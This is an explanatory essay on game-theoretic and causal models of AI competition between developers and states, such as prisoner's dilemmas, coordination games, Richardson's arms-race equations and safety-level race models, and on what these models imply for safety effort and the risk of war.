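# Arms race or mediated escalation: choosing a model of AI competition

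## What the two kinds of model try to explain

Writers usually describe the competition among companies and governments to build advanced AI as an arms race. The phrase conflates two dangers. Rivals in a hurry may skip tests and precautions and release systems that cause unintended harm. The rivalry may also worsen relations between states until one attacks another.

A race model is a game-theory model in which rivals choose between speed and safety, and each one's best choice depends on what the others do. A mediated escalation model is a causal model in which AI competition changes the chance of conflict through intermediate variables, such as how threatened a rival government feels. "Mediated escalation model" is a descriptive label for a family of arguments, not an established name.

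### Competitors and outcomes

Companies compete for customers and investment. The leading ones are not building weapons, as CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out, and revenue and market share are the best measures of how they are doing. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) describes the leading American and Chinese firms as being in something close to a zero-sum game, where one firm's gain is another's loss. It says that viewing nations the same way is tempting but misleading, because a technology that raises productivity can make many countries richer at once. States compete for security as well as wealth, and they command armed forces.

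The first outcome is a fall in companies' or states' safety effort, meaning the time, money and delay a developer accepts to make a system less dangerous. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021) describes the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous aerodynamic condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case is good evidence that haste cuts testing but weaker evidence that foreign rivals cause the haste. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, did link haste to foreign rivalry when he ordered the use of AI in a range of military systems. He said that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment,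 meaning systems whose aims do not quite match their users' (quoted in Lawfare).

The second outcome is armed conflict. Governments, not companies, decide whether to go to war, although a company can build the AI that frightens a foreign government. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which concerns a race to artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), describes one route to war. A state that cannot keep pace with an adversary's arms may try to disrupt them instead, and it might risk war to stop an adversary's AI project that it sees as a threat to its existence.

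Race models mostly explain the first outcome. Their players typically choose how fast to go, with payoffs that reflect winning, losing and accidents, and usually cannot attack each other. Mediated escalation models mostly explain the second. Some of the disagreement over whether "the AI race" is dangerous is therefore about which outcome matters. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, Burdette and three colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examine six pathways to war, beginning with shifts in the balance of power. Even if they are right that war is unlikely, developers may still be cutting tests.

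The outcomes can move in opposite directions. A state that takes great care may end up with a powerful system that does exactly what its leaders want, and a rival could well find that system more alarming than a faulty one. One outcome can also lead to the other. Scharre warns that a military system rushed into service could have an accident that sets off unintended escalation. In that case a race model is one part of a larger causal model.

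### The games

A game specifies the players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. Analysts then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, because a driver who switched to the right alone would risk a collision. Everyone driving on the right is also an equilibrium, so a game can have more than one, and the players may not like the one they are in.

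In this made-up example, two AI developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 from care and 4 from speed. If B is fast, A gets 0 from care and 1 from speed. Speed gives A one more point either way. B has the same payoffs, so both go fast and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It is the limiting case of a race model because each side's best choice is the same whatever its rival does.

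The game changes if a developer that goes fast alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because an accident would hurt it as well. Care becomes the best reply to care (3 against 2), while speed remains the best reply to speed (1 against 0). This is a coordination game: it has two equilibria, one better for everybody, and the players' difficulty is to arrive at the better one together. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) uses the version known as the Stag Hunt, which comes from Rousseau. If all the hunters hold their posts, they all eat stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing.

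In the coordination game, A's best choice depends on the probability p that A assigns to B being careful. A earns an average of 3p by being careful and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p by going fast. Being careful is therefore better only if p is above one half. Two developers who would both prefer mutual caution can end up racing because each doubts that the other will be careful.

The policies that would help depend on which game a policymaker is in. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, trust does not help, because A would go fast even if it were certain that B would be cautious. Someone has to change the payoffs, for instance by penalising haste. In the coordination game, good information may be enough. Jervis argues, for example, that inspection can ease the problem when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to. He adds that defection is no longer the only rational move when a prisoner's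 dilemma is repeated indefinitely.

### Mediators and confounders

A causal model describes what would happen to one thing if another changed. It doesn't have to assume that anyone picks a best reply.

A mediator is a variable on the path between a cause and its outcome. Suppose a state announces a large military AI programme, its neighbour's government comes to fear an attack, and the neighbour puts its forces on alert. The fear is the mediator. If the announcement had come with inspections that removed the fear, the neighbour might not have gone on alert. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, build models of this kind to ask how smaller wars could draw in great powers as AI advances. One model breaks the path into stages: a smaller war occurs, great powers become involved on opposing sides, pressure to escalate builds, and attempts to calm things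 down fail. Great powers' perception of threat is one of five intermediate variables that recur across their pathways. They assess the direction in which each quantity moves, but not the size of the change.

A confounder causes both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so makes them vary together. For example, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Ron Smith, 2020) mentions that two countries' military spending may rise together because both are arming against a third. An observer who looks only at the pair might think each is reacting to the other, but if one cut its budget, the other would not change its spending in response.

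To learn whether AI competition raises the chance of war, an analyst should compare cases in which the confounder is the same but let the mediator vary. Comparing only cases with equal fear would leave out any effect that competition has through fear. Statisticians have formulas for separating the part of an effect that passes through a mediator from the rest. Hostility between two states is hard to handle because it can be both a confounder and a mediator. An old territorial dispute may push them into AI competition and towards war, and the competition may then make the hostility worse.

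### From Richardson's equations to the security dilemma

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist better known for the mathematics of weather, began describing the causes of war in equations while he served with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His arms race model has two of them:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

x and y are the levels of arms of two countries, A and B, and dx/dt is the rate at which A's arms are growing. The term ky is A's reaction to B's arms, which is stronger when k is larger. The term −ax is what Richardson calls fatigue, the drag of A's existing arms on further growth. The constant g is grievance, a push that does not depend on either country's arms. In the second equation, l, b and h play the same roles for B. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, ties the drag to objections to the cost of rearmament. He also lets g and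 h be negative, so that goodwill can reduce arms.

The result depends on whether fatigue outweighs reaction, that is, whether ab is greater than kl. If k and l are 1, a and b are 2, and both grievances are 3, the two countries settle at an arms level of 3, where the upward push (3 + 3) equals the drag (2 × 3). If k and l are instead 2 and a and b are 1, the push at that level is 9 and the drag only 3, and the gap widens as arms increase. In the model, arms then grow exponentially without limit.

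Richardson found that the military spending of the two European alliances grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, and he took this as support for his model. The support is weak because, as Smith points out, domestic pressures in each country or a common enemy would produce the same growth. Smith adds that most surveys of later work find limited evidence for stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model better from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. Smith also cites the criticism that the model doesn't include any decision to use force. Richardson suggested that runaway arming could lead to war, but Smith notes that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead.

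Richardson's countries also do not deliberate. He wrote that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and he called this treatment of large groups a caricature. Jervis explains why governments that do think might behave in much the same way. He writes about the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. For example, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

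Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Where defence has the advantage, a state can restore its security by adding less than its rival added. Each response is then smaller than the last, and the build-up dies away, which corresponds to low values of k and l in Richardson's notation. Where attack has the advantage, states react strongly and early. Jervis thinks Richardson's theory fits the years before 1914 well. Most European leaders at that time believed that attack would win quickly, and they armed accordingly, although trenches and machine guns later proved them wrong.

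Both kinds of model also include a state's beliefs about its rival. Jervis describes the perception of threat as a state's estimate of how likely the other is to cooperate, which is the probability p of the coordination game. Many accounts of escalation treat perceived threat as a mediator, in the fuller sense of how much harm a state believes a rival is able and willing to do to it. With a race model, an analyst can take the belief as given and work out the best reply, but a mediated escalation model has to include the belief's causes and effects.

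### Finishing lines and build-ups

Unlike a race between athletes, an arms race has no finishing line, and this makes a large difference to how it is modelled. When two firms pursue the same patent, the first to reach it takes the prize and the contest ends. Their behaviour depends on how far they have left to go and on the first-mover advantage, which is what a competitor gains by reaching a capability first rather than second. In an open-ended build-up, each side watches the other's stock of weapons and can always add to its own, so reaching a given level doesn't settle the contest. Richardson's equations describe this process.

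AI fits neither pattern exactly. Scharre objects to the term "arms race" first because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon, and most of its uses are civilian. His second objection is that military spending on AI does not fit the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which the military spending of two or more rivals must grow abnormally fast at the same time. Wallace puts that growth above 10 per cent a year, and sometimes as high as 20 to 25, against a historical norm of 4 to 5. Scharre cites an estimate that American defence research and development on AI came to $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget.

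That figure is a share for a single year, whereas Wallace's test is about growth. It still supports Scharre's conclusion for 2020, because even doubling AI spending would have added less than one per cent to the total. It does not show whether the conclusion holds for later years, and someone who counted only spending on military AI might find growth that easily passed the test. Scharre does not count private investment, which was already far larger, because most of it does not go into weapons.

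His own history also shows that a technology can redistribute power between states without any arms race in Wallace's sense, so the objection offers limited comfort. Between 1830 and 1890 output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, and rose by 7 per cent in Russia, which did not. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land surface. Industrial technology was highly general-purpose, and it still changed which states could conquer which.

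Parts of AI competition may still resemble each pattern. If some level of capability gave whoever reached it first a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, that level would be a finishing line. Whether such a level exists is disputed. Autonomous weapons may fit the other pattern, because a state can accumulate them and a rival can respond. Scharre prefers to call military competition in AI a security dilemma, and his main example is speed. If one side's machines decide faster than people can, the other side feels pressure to take people out of its own decisions, and both may end up with less control over a war than before.

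He also advises governments to stop announcing an AI arms race, because the claim may encourage others to take shortcuts on testing. In the coordination game, an official who declares that everyone is racing makes each listener think the others are less likely to be careful. Once a listener puts that probability below one half, going fast is the better choice.

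## Modelling a national race as a choice between speed and caution

Whether two countries face a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game depends on their payoffs. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives those payoffs from four quantities. Its two countries, modelled on the United States and China, compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance.

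### The one-shot game

Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one. Accelerating means moving resources from reducing risk to gaining speed. Abraham and colleagues leave companies out of the game because they assume that governments direct them.

Exactly one of the two countries develops AGI first. It receives payoff A, and the other receives payoff B. B is positive because the second country can still adopt the technology, and A − B is the first-mover advantage. If both countries accelerate or both are cautious, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country is first with probability x, which is below one half.

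If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c when AGI arrives. It stands for misuse, loss of control over the system and instability between great powers. Both pay it even if the cautious country wins. One country's expected payoffs are therefore:

| | Rival cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

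If the rival is cautious, accelerating changes the country's payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, which is the lower payoff minus the upper one. The first term is the extra chance of arriving first multiplied by the value of arriving first. The country gains by accelerating if this term is larger than c.

If the rival accelerates, the country incurs c whatever it does, so c drops out of the comparison. Accelerating then gains the country (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is always positive. In this game, the best response to a rival that accelerates is therefore to accelerate too, however large the danger.

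When (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country ends up worse off by c than if both had been cautious. When the product is less than c, the game is a coordination game.

Take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of arriving first from 50 to 70 per cent, and arriving first is worth 80 more than arriving second, so the reward for accelerating is 0.2 × 80 = 16. With c = 10 the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

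| c = 10 | Country 2 cautious | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 cautious** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

With c = 30 it is a coordination game:

| c = 30 | Country 2 cautious | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 cautious** | 60, 60 | 14, 46 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 46, 14 | 30, 30 |

As in the earlier coordination game, caution is the better choice only if a country trusts its rival enough. Let q be the probability that a country assigns to its rival being cautious. Accelerating brings a reward of 16 whatever the rival does, but it causes the loss c only if the rival was going to be cautious. Caution is therefore better when q × c is greater than 16. With c = 30, q has to be above 53 per cent, while with c = 160 it has to be above only 10 per cent. A greater danger reduces the trust that caution requires, but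 in this game it never makes caution the best reply to a racing rival.

A government could also raise B to 60, perhaps through a promise to share the benefits of AGI, or raise x to 0.4, which means making haste less useful. Either change would cut the reward for accelerating to 8 and turn the first table into a coordination game.

### Repeated rounds and the threat of retaliation

Governments revise their plans as technology advances, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round. Here p is the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round. If AGI does not arrive, each country collects an interim return, such as income from less advanced AI, and they play again. If it does, the game ends with the payoffs above. The interim return is C for each country if both are cautious, D for each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone.

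Suppose first that each country picks one strategy and keeps to it. Mutual caution is then an equilibrium when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

In the example with c = 10, the square bracket equals 6. If AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving each round, the left side is 0.67, so caution has to yield only 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is one in two, caution has to yield 6 more. A long wait for AGI gives interim returns more weight, which favours caution only if caution yields more than accelerating alone. If faster development means more products to sell, F is larger than C and a long wait makes caution harder to sustain.

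Now suppose that countries can react to each other. Both stay cautious until one accelerates, and after that both accelerate for good. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Rearranged, the condition for it to sustain caution is

c + (p/(1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

The left side is what a country loses by cheating: the cost c, which it can no longer avoid, and any interim income that mutual caution would have brought over the remaining rounds. The right side is what it gains: the head start, which counts only if AGI arrives in the round in which the country cheats, and one round of extra interim income.

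If interim returns are all equal, the condition in the example with c = 10 is 10 > 16(1 − p), so p must be above 0.375. Two countries that would certainly accelerate if there were only one round can therefore stay cautious as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the current round is below 62.5 per cent.

The threat is fragile, though. Suppose p is 0.9 and any country that accelerates, alone or with its rival, earns just 1 more per round than it would under mutual caution. Over the expected wait, these gains total 9, which nearly cancels the loss of 10, so cheating becomes worthwhile. Retaliation also depends on detecting cheating, so Abraham and colleagues stress methods of verifying what a rival is doing.

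They also hold p constant, which they list as a limit. If AGI becomes likelier as research advances, both countries may foresee a round in which the head start will outweigh the punishment, so that each will accelerate whatever has happened before. With equal interim returns, the threat of retaliation then cannot deter acceleration in the round before it, or in the one before that, by the same backward reasoning that prevents cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

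Root (2026) is less hopeful about repetition in a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Repeated play makes the competition worse in his model, as do destabilising new weapons and the option of a preemptive strike. He finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge once he adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

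### Relaxing the assumptions

The two countries in the RAND game are identical. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead models a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which either pauses or races towards superintelligence. A country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins causes none. If the winner takes the whole prize and luck has little effect on who wins, then by the paper's formulas two evenly matched countries can sustain a mutual pause when catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.

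If the frontrunner has a lead that would win it 95 per cent of contests between equally cautious countries, its best choice is to pause whatever the laggard does. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 5 to 19 per cent by racing while the frontrunner pauses, and it will do so unless catastrophe is at least about 3.9 times as bad as winning is good. An agreement between unequal countries therefore has to satisfy the one that is behind, a problem that cannot arise in RAND's symmetrical tables.

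Roussel and colleagues also assume that the risk of catastrophe depends only on the winner's precautions, so a country that stays cautious against a racing rival may prevent catastrophe for both by winning. Under that assumption, a cautious country in the RAND example avoids the cost c 30 per cent of the time against a racing rival, and caution is the best choice whatever the rival does once c is above about 53. In the original game, speed is always the best reply to speed only because the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries may well be more dangerous than one.

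They also assume that both governments judge the risks alike. Suppose that country 1 puts c at 10, country 2 puts it at 30, and each knows the other's view. Country 1 accelerates whatever country 2 does. Country 2 would prefer mutual caution but accelerates in reply, so the less worried government determines the outcome for both. If country 2 does not know country 1's view, it will still accelerate if it thinks the chance that country 1 is unworried is above 47 per cent.

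Judgements can differ even among people advising one government. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises on how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought that AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response than the others did. A single national value for A − B is therefore a considerable simplification.

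The order of the payoffs matters too. If a follower could profit from the leader's work, so that B was 120 while A stayed at 100, the reward for accelerating would be −4 and caution would be the best choice whatever the rival did. A and B also combine the gains from developing AGI with those from adopting it across the economy, though a country could come second in development and first in adoption. A paper from RAND (2026) describes national competition as five related races, including those to develop AGI, to gain military power from AI and to adopt it across the economy. The order of the payoffs may differ between these races.

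Finally, AGI is certain to arrive in the RAND game, so if both countries are cautious, each still has an even chance of coming second. Roussel and colleagues say that their model allows for doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, and that such doubt favours a pause. In their formulas, however, the two countries' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always succeeds. Their uncertainty variable measures how much luck affects who wins, and the more luck matters, the less a country gains by cutting corners.

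### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

Some writers regard the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma that no treaty could end. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that arms control would be unstable because a country that fell months behind might stay behind permanently. Hunter Ash, a commentator, argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons because a country can build a nuclear weapon without ever firing it, whereas building a superintelligence means using it. He adds that a country that has held back cannot retaliate once its rival succeeds, and concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent.

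In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, a philosophy teacher quotes both arguments and replies with another game. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gets W and its rival gets −W. The winner loses control with probability r, in which case both sides get −K. A side that builds while its rival holds back can expect (1 − r)W − rK, which exceeds 0 only if r is below W/(W + K). Above that level the game is a Stag Hunt, the coordination game described earlier.

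If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the dividing line is 50 per cent, close to Ash's figure. It falls to 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. A commenter on the post objects that winning might be as good as catastrophe is bad, for instance to a leader who expects superintelligence to defeat ageing. That would move the line back up to 50 per cent.

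Crossing the line makes an agreement possible, but not easy. If K is nine times W and the risk is 10 per cent, a country would have to be certain that its rival would comply. At a risk of 20 per cent, it would need to be about 44 per cent confident. The post accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

In the RAND game, a worse outcome for the loser (a lower B) raises the reward for accelerating, so it can change which kind of game the countries are in. In the forum game it never does, because the two games differ in what happens when both countries hold back. In the RAND game both continue at the slower pace and one of them still wins, whereas in the forum game nobody builds superintelligence, so a country has no reason to fear coming second to a rival that complies. Fear of losing is therefore a stronger argument against an agreement to slow down than against an agreement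 to stop.

The most developed reply is Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which compares a country's payoff from deploying AGI with its payoff from letting a rival deploy it. Suppose that a controlled AGI is worth 100 to the country that deploys it and nothing to its rival, that the chance of keeping control is one half, that deployment reduces the payoff by 10, and that catastrophe reduces each country's payoff by 1,000. The country that deploys can expect 50 − 500 − 10 = −460, and the one that waits can expect −500. Deploying is better by 40 however large the loss from catastrophe, because both countries bear that loss equally. Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions in which a country deploys even though it expects a loss. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the idea to Washington and Beijing, on the grounds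 that both know the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

Tan acknowledges that his comparison leaves out the case in which neither country deploys, which would give both of them 0. His model begins with the race under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given, whereas the RAND game begins earlier, when each country can still choose. His comparison corresponds to the right-hand column of the RAND tables, where c also drops out. The two sides of the dispute therefore largely agree on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race, but disagree about whether the rival is certain to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that one country's racing makes its opponent more likely to race, an effect that a game with simultaneous choices cannot represent.

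Tan's argument that a country may believe its own AGI would be safer than its rival's is harder to answer. If the country puts its chance of keeping control at 60 per cent and its rival's at 50, and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, then its expected loss is 100 lower if it deploys first than if its rival does. This gives it an extra reason to deploy first, and a greater danger would make it hurry more. Such beliefs would not remove the cautious equilibrium from the forum game, because a mutual pause exposes nobody to either system, but a pause would require more trust.

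A large enough first-mover advantage turns the RAND game back into a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 30, this happens once A is above 170. This calculation holds c fixed as the prize grows, which *The Manhattan Trap* gives reason to doubt. It argues that a technology capable of giving one state a decisive military advantage would, for the same reason, make a race for it more dangerous. If c grows in proportion to A − B, the size of the prize no longer affects which game the countries are in. With x = 0.3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is less than a fifth of A − B and a coordination game if it is more.

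An observer also cannot tell which game two countries are playing from the fact that both are racing, since mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both games. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The other cities' haste is not evidence of what is inside. Similarly, a government that sees its rival accelerate may conclude that the rival would never agree to slow down, when the rival is accelerating only because it expects everyone else to.

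## Modelling how rivalry lowers developers' safety effort

In the games between countries, each side is either cautious or fast, but developers can cut safety by degrees, for example by dropping one test or ten. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who do this, and much of the later work starts from that model.

### A sliding scale of safety

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, which represents its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. If it is 0.7, the AI has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

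Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's win than its own. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses a safety level L, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below L − D, which gives it an expected payoff of about L − D. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − e)L. Overtaking therefore doesn't pay when

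L − D ≤ (1 − e)L, or L ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without tempting the follower to overtake, so it sets its safety level at the smaller of 1 and D/e, the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

If the leader's lead, D, is 0.2 and e = 1, its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If e = 0.4, the level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Overtaking and accepting defeat (0.6 × 0.5) are then each worth 0.3 to the follower. If the leader tried a level of 0.7, overtaking would be worth 0.5 and accepting defeat only 0.42, so the follower would cut its own safety and win. The leader can choose complete safety and still win only if its lead is at least e.

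The stronger team wins in both examples, so the follower's presence changes only how dangerous the winner's AI is. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) proposes reducing that danger by lowering enmity. Developers would pledge in advance to give away a share of any extremely large profits. Suppose D = 0.2, e = 1, and both teams pledge half the prize to causes they value at 60 per cent as much as keeping the money. Effective enmity then falls to 0.625 and the leader's safety level rises to 0.32. By the paper's formulas, both teams gain: the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.26, and the follower's from 0 to about 0.1. The proposal's weakness is enforcement, since a winner might become powerful enough to break its pledge.

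### More teams and more knowledge

With more than two teams, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the team in second place. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. A larger µ means capability matters more relative to corner-cutting. The average gap between the best two teams is then µ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams. This gap is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five, so with more teams, the runner-up is usually closer and the winner less careful.

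What the teams know also matters. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners on safety would change the result. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the danger comes from close races. This makes openness the most dangerous condition in the first row, but in the third, where enmity and µ are both low, openness is safer than private knowledge.

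Extra teams always add to the danger in the first and last columns. In the middle column they can reduce it when µ is large, because a weak, risk-taking team is then unlikely to beat all the others. This exception is minor, since with e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the danger only where the chance of disaster has already fallen to about 5 per cent. A different kind of model also links more competitors to greater haste. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and others, who find that a more fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

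### How luck changes the value of information

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption in a model of two states developing a dangerous military technology. A higher score only improves a state's odds of winning, and the size of the improvement depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. By their formula, a state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6, and almost always if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches its value in the original model, the smaller of 1 and D/e.

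More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners. Decisiveness (m) also determines whether openness is harmful. In the paper's main example (µ = 1.44, e = 0.9), public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6, and safer when it is below. Public knowledge leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut safety drastically if they learn they are close. When luck plays a larger part, close rivals gain less by cutting corners and quickly become more careful, while states that cannot see their rivals' capabilities adjust more slowly.

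It is hard to say which side of that line AI is on, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is difficult to quantify. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), suggests a rule of thumb. If developers can reach advanced AI by applying more computing power to known algorithms, an existing lead is a large advantage and the race is decisive. If nobody knows which algorithms will work, luck matters more.

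Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with four historical cases. In two of them the United States believed it was behind:

- In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States did not give up but built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.
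- The launch of Sputnik that same year showed publicly that the two countries were close in space technology. The United States gave its delayed satellite programme priority and launched a satellite four months later.

In the other two cases, South Africa hid its nuclear weapons and set off no race, and most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have stayed within the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The four cases show that the model's logic is plausible, but they are a weak test of it because there is only one case for each combination of gap (large or small) and knowledge (public or private), and the missile case is about how many weapons a state built, not how carefully it built them.

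The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser also runs dangerous tests, overall safety becomes a shared good to which each state contributes too little. If neither state knows any capabilities, enmity is 1, and both states' precautions count equally, then each state chooses half the safety level it otherwise would, unless safety was already at its maximum. This is relevant to AI because several developers may be running powerful systems by the time one pulls ahead.

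### When developers copy whoever is winning

Developers may not calculate equilibria. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread as players imitate others with higher payoffs. Players also occasionally try a different strategy at random.

Pairs of developers race through a series of rounds. A developer that plays SAFE pays a cost c and moves at speed 1. One that plays UNSAFE pays nothing and moves at speed s, which is greater than 1. The two divide a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds. In the simpler version that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, use, a developer's payoff from one round is:

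| | Rival SAFE | Rival UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| **UNSAFE** | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, this becomes:

| | Rival SAFE | Rival UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **UNSAFE** | 2.4 | 2 |

UNSAFE earns 1.4 more whatever the rival does. The round is not a prisoner's dilemma, however, because two unsafe developers get 2 each and two safe ones only 1. The harm has to come from somewhere else, and Han and colleagues add it as a risk of disaster. A developer that always plays UNSAFE loses everything it has earned with probability p, and one that does so half the time loses everything with half that probability. (Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, later had pairs of people play a version of this race.)

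There is also a prize B for the first developer to complete W rounds' worth of work, which the two share if they finish together. Take B = 10,000 and W = 100. The model averages each developer's payoff over the rounds it plays, and with p = 0.6 the averages are:

| p = 0.6 | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Always SAFE** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Always UNSAFE** | 61 | 31 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. With p = 0.9 the bottom row falls to 15 and 8, which makes it a coordination game.

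In a large population, the strategy more likely to take over is the one that earns more against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That is UNSAFE when p is 0.6 and SAFE when it is 0.9. If the prize is much larger than the income from each round, two thresholds follow:

- Developers are better off if all are safe when p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33 per cent in the example.
- Safety spreads by imitation only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent.

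When p is between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe play spreads although everyone would do better with safety, and regulation helps. Above 0.78, developers become safe without regulation. Han and colleagues conclude that forcing developers to be safe does harm when p is below 0.33. At p = 0.2, for example, two unsafe developers average 62 each, while two safe ones average 51.

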